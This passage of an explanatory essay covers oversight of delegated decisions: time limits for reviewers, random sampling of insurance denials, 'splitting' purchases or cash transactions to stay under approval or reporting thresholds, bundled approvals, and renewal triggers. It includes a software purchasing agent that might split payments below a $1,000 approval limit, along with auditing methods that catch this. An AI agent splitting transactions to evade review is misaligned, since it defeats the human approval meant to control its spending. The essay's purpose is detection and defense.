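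Giving reviewers more time doesn't guarantee that they will think more carefully, as the robo-signing case shows. A reviewer can open a file and answer emails until the time is up. Five minutes is also more than an obvious billing error needs and not enough for a complicated illness. Requiring the reviewer to note a relevant fact from the file would be harder to fake, unless software filled in the fact too.

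Random sampling takes much less time. An independent doctor could re-examine 300 denials from scratch in 50 hours, at ten minutes each. If 5% of denials were wrong, the sample would usually contain between 8 and 22 wrong ones, enough to reveal a serious problem. Appeals are a weaker check because they come mainly from the most persistent patients. But sampling helps patients outside the sample only if the insurer goes back and corrects their cases, and it can easily miss a rare but disastrous error.

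Sampling single actions is also a poor way to find splitting. If an auditor checks a random 5% of the company's purchases, the sample has only about a 12% chance of including two or more of the twelve $900 payments, and one payment alone would look normal. The auditor would do better to pick a few vendors at random and add up everything the company paid each one.

Renewal conditions prevent one old approval from covering more and more cases. An insurer could require doctors to reconsider a test's place on the list every year, or whenever outside reviewers overturn more than 10% of the denials they examine. The software agent might need renewed approval when spending on one vendor passes last year's total. Someone has to monitor these conditions, and work may have to pause while people decide. People can also avoid review by staying just short of the trigger, or a manager may bundle the decisions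 again by renewing 60 permissions on one screen without reading them.

Remedies for splitting can also lead to bundling, because every counter creates more requests and a busy manager may approve them together. Cash reporting has a similar difficulty on a much larger scale, since US institutions file more than 20 million cash reports a year. Before choosing a limit, a company can see how many requests it would create by testing it on past purchases, as Waghmare and Sufi tested their rule on recorded agent runs.

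### How common is it?

Case reports show that people split and bundle decisions, but not how often. TRAC's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, a page from a project that tracks federal prosecutions, listed four convictions in a partial count for fiscal year 2026. That number depends on which cases prosecutors pursue as well as on how many people split cash transactions to avoid reporting, and those who do so successfully may never appear in any record.

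The bundling figures are incomplete too. ProPublica obtained a count of denials but couldn't establish how many claims PxDx approved, or how many of the denials were wrong. Its account also relies partly on anonymous former employees, and Cigna disputes it. Anthropic could report only a campaign it had detected, so its report can't show how many others went unnoticed.

Companies could check their own purchase records for splitting. If an agent needs approval for purchases above $1,000, an auditor could compare the number of purchases between $900 and $1,000 with the number between $1,000 and $1,100. A large cluster just below the limit would suggest splitting, but vendors also often charge $999, so the auditor would still have to look at what the agent bought.
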